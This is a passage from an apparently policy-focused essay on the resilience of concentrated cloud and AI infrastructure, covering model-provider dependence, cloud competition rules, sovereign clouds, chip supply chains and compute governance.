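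*The AI Resilience Gap* argues for treating a model provider as a possible critical third party when many services depend on it, even if no single use is essential. A bank might use one model to answer customers, check documents and help its programmers, and learn only during an outage how much work stops at once. The paper notes that existing rules already require financial firms to plan for losing their AI systems, as for any other technology.

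The case against designating model providers now is that few financial firms let models run important services alone, and that switching models is usually easier than switching cloud providers. This is a reasonable argument for light rules, but it is hard to check without knowing which firms depend on which models. Collecting that information would cost much less than supervising the providers, and would show whether further regulation is needed.

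A sensible rule would also cover answers that get worse without an outage. The paper suggests that firms set a minimum accuracy for important AI systems, test them regularly with questions whose answers they know, and switch to the fallback if accuracy drops below the minimum. Model providers could help by announcing model changes in advance.

### Would more competition make the cloud safer?

In *Outage Chaos* (2026), Mir writes for the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), an American digital rights group, that a resilient internet requires stronger antitrust law and interoperability rules, which make services work together. In its 2023 comments to the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the EFF had already welcomed an American inquiry into cloud companies' business practices. After the AWS outage of October 2025, a letter to the FTC's chairman, quoted by CyberScoop, said that overreliance on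 a few providers was endangering national security and commerce.

The argument has a sound economic basis. The Carnegie Endowment's *Effects of Cloud Market Concentration* (2022) explains that providers in a concentrated market have less reason to make their services portable. In the earlier example, if common standards cut the cost of a full copy on a second cloud from 1.6 to 1.2 million dollars, the copy would become a better choice than a second region at an hourly loss of 229,000 dollars instead of 381,000. More companies would then buy that protection without being required to.

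The EU's Data Act, which has applied since September 2025, limits the notice period for leaving a cloud provider to two months and requires providers to help customers move. From January 2027, it also bans switching charges. Britain's competition authority, the CMA, found in 2025 that fewer than 1 percent of customers changed providers each year. It concluded that AWS and Microsoft had entrenched market power, but Stan reports that it accepted voluntary commitments instead of imposing binding rules.

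The providers reply that their market is highly competitive. Microsoft, in its response to the CMA, pointed to record investment and rapid change driven by AI. A low switching rate alone also does not prove customers are trapped, since they may stay because they are satisfied. These are good answers to a charge of overcharging, but satisfied customers still share a dependence on the same providers and lose service in an outage.

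Rules that make it easier to switch cloud providers will probably help less than their supporters hope. Moving 100 terabytes out of AWS costs under $10,000 at its usual list prices, far less than rewriting software that depends on Amazon's own services. Customers who leave may also choose another of the three largest clouds.

Breaking up the cloud companies would not immediately produce independent backups either, since the new companies would start with copies of the same software. The Open Markets Institute's *Engineering the Cloud Commons* cites the CrowdStrike outage of 2024 as an example of the danger of centralised control. A faulty update from a security company crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, but customers spread across many small cloud companies could also have installed that update.

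Competition law is even weaker against the most concentrated suppliers. As Akimitsu points out, an American merger review cannot create a second maker of EUV machines or reach a Chinese refinery.

### What a sovereign cloud removes

A *sovereign cloud* keeps data and operations under the control of a particular country or region. Its supporters want protection from orders by foreign authorities as well as from accidents, but designs differ in how much protection they provide.

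Amazon opened a European Sovereign Cloud in Germany in January 2026, with a separate European company, staff who live in the EU and systems meant to keep working if links to the rest of AWS fail. Its owner is still American, so a legal conflict with Washington remains possible. In France, Orange and Capgemini offer Microsoft's software through their company Bleu, and Thales controls a similar venture that uses Google's. French ownership makes these services harder for Washington to command, but they still need American software updates. European companies such as OVHcloud are less dependent on American suppliers because they use mostly open-source software.

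Nearly all of them buy their AI accelerators from Nvidia, which has them made by TSMC. Europe's fastest supercomputer, Jupiter, in Germany, contains about 24,000 Nvidia chips. Open-source projects such as the messaging service Signal, which went down with AWS in 2025, have a similar dependence. Tech Policy Press' *Amazon Cloud Outage Reveals Democratic Deficit in Relying on Big Tech* argues that they avoided the technology companies' business model but moved their vulnerability "one layer down" to those companies' infrastructure.

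A European sovereign cloud that still relies on imported chips gives substantial protection from sudden coercion, but much less from a long embargo. The US government can order an American cloud company to close a customer's account or hand over its data immediately. If it stops chip exports instead, the accelerators already in a European data centre keep working, and the customer has months or years to respond.

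Moving to national or smaller providers may reduce reliability. In September 2025 a fire at a South Korean government data centre stopped 647 public systems and destroyed files from a staff storage service. The files were lost despite national control because they had no outside backup. Small providers also have fewer customers among whom to spread the cost of specialists and spare sites. The Carnegie Endowment notes that large providers may be better able to comply with rules on where data must stay, so sovereignty laws can strengthen the hyperscalers.

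### Does concentration make AI easier to govern?

Some researchers see an advantage in the small number of suppliers. Sastry, Heim and colleagues argued in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) that computing power is easier to govern than data or algorithms, because governments can detect large data centres, count chips and deny them to particular users, and because only a few companies make the chips. A government that wanted to know who could train a very powerful model could require reports from chip makers and large cloud providers. If there were hundreds of independent suppliers, it would miss more of them.

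The paper itself warns that such controls could invade privacy and concentrate power, and it recommends leaving small-scale computing alone. Critics also doubt how much counting chips can reveal. In *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024), Sara Hooker argues that the link between a model's training compute and its risks is uncertain and keeps changing. If better methods let developers build equally capable models with a tenth of the compute, a reporting threshold that once covered every dangerous model would miss some.

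A government that denies chips to other countries can also weaken its own power to do so, as the United States did when its export controls gave Chinese chip designers more customers. A foreign customer may not see another government's control over its computing as good governance. American lawmakers proposed in 2025 that exported AI chips be able to verify their location. Nvidia opposes building remote shutdown switches into its chips. If a government required such switches, it could stop accelerators in a sovereign cloud after delivery, and the customer would lose much of the protection it had paid for.

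Many remedies for accidents don't conflict with this kind of governance. A TSMC fab in Arizona, a gallium plant in Australia and a second cloud region don't change the number of chip designers or foundry companies. New accelerator makers and large private stocks of chips conflict with it more. Even there, the number of suppliers may matter less than whether their governments cooperate. Financial regulators supervise thousands of banks, so overseeing three foundries that all reported their sales would be manageable, while one that refused to report could leave a large gap.
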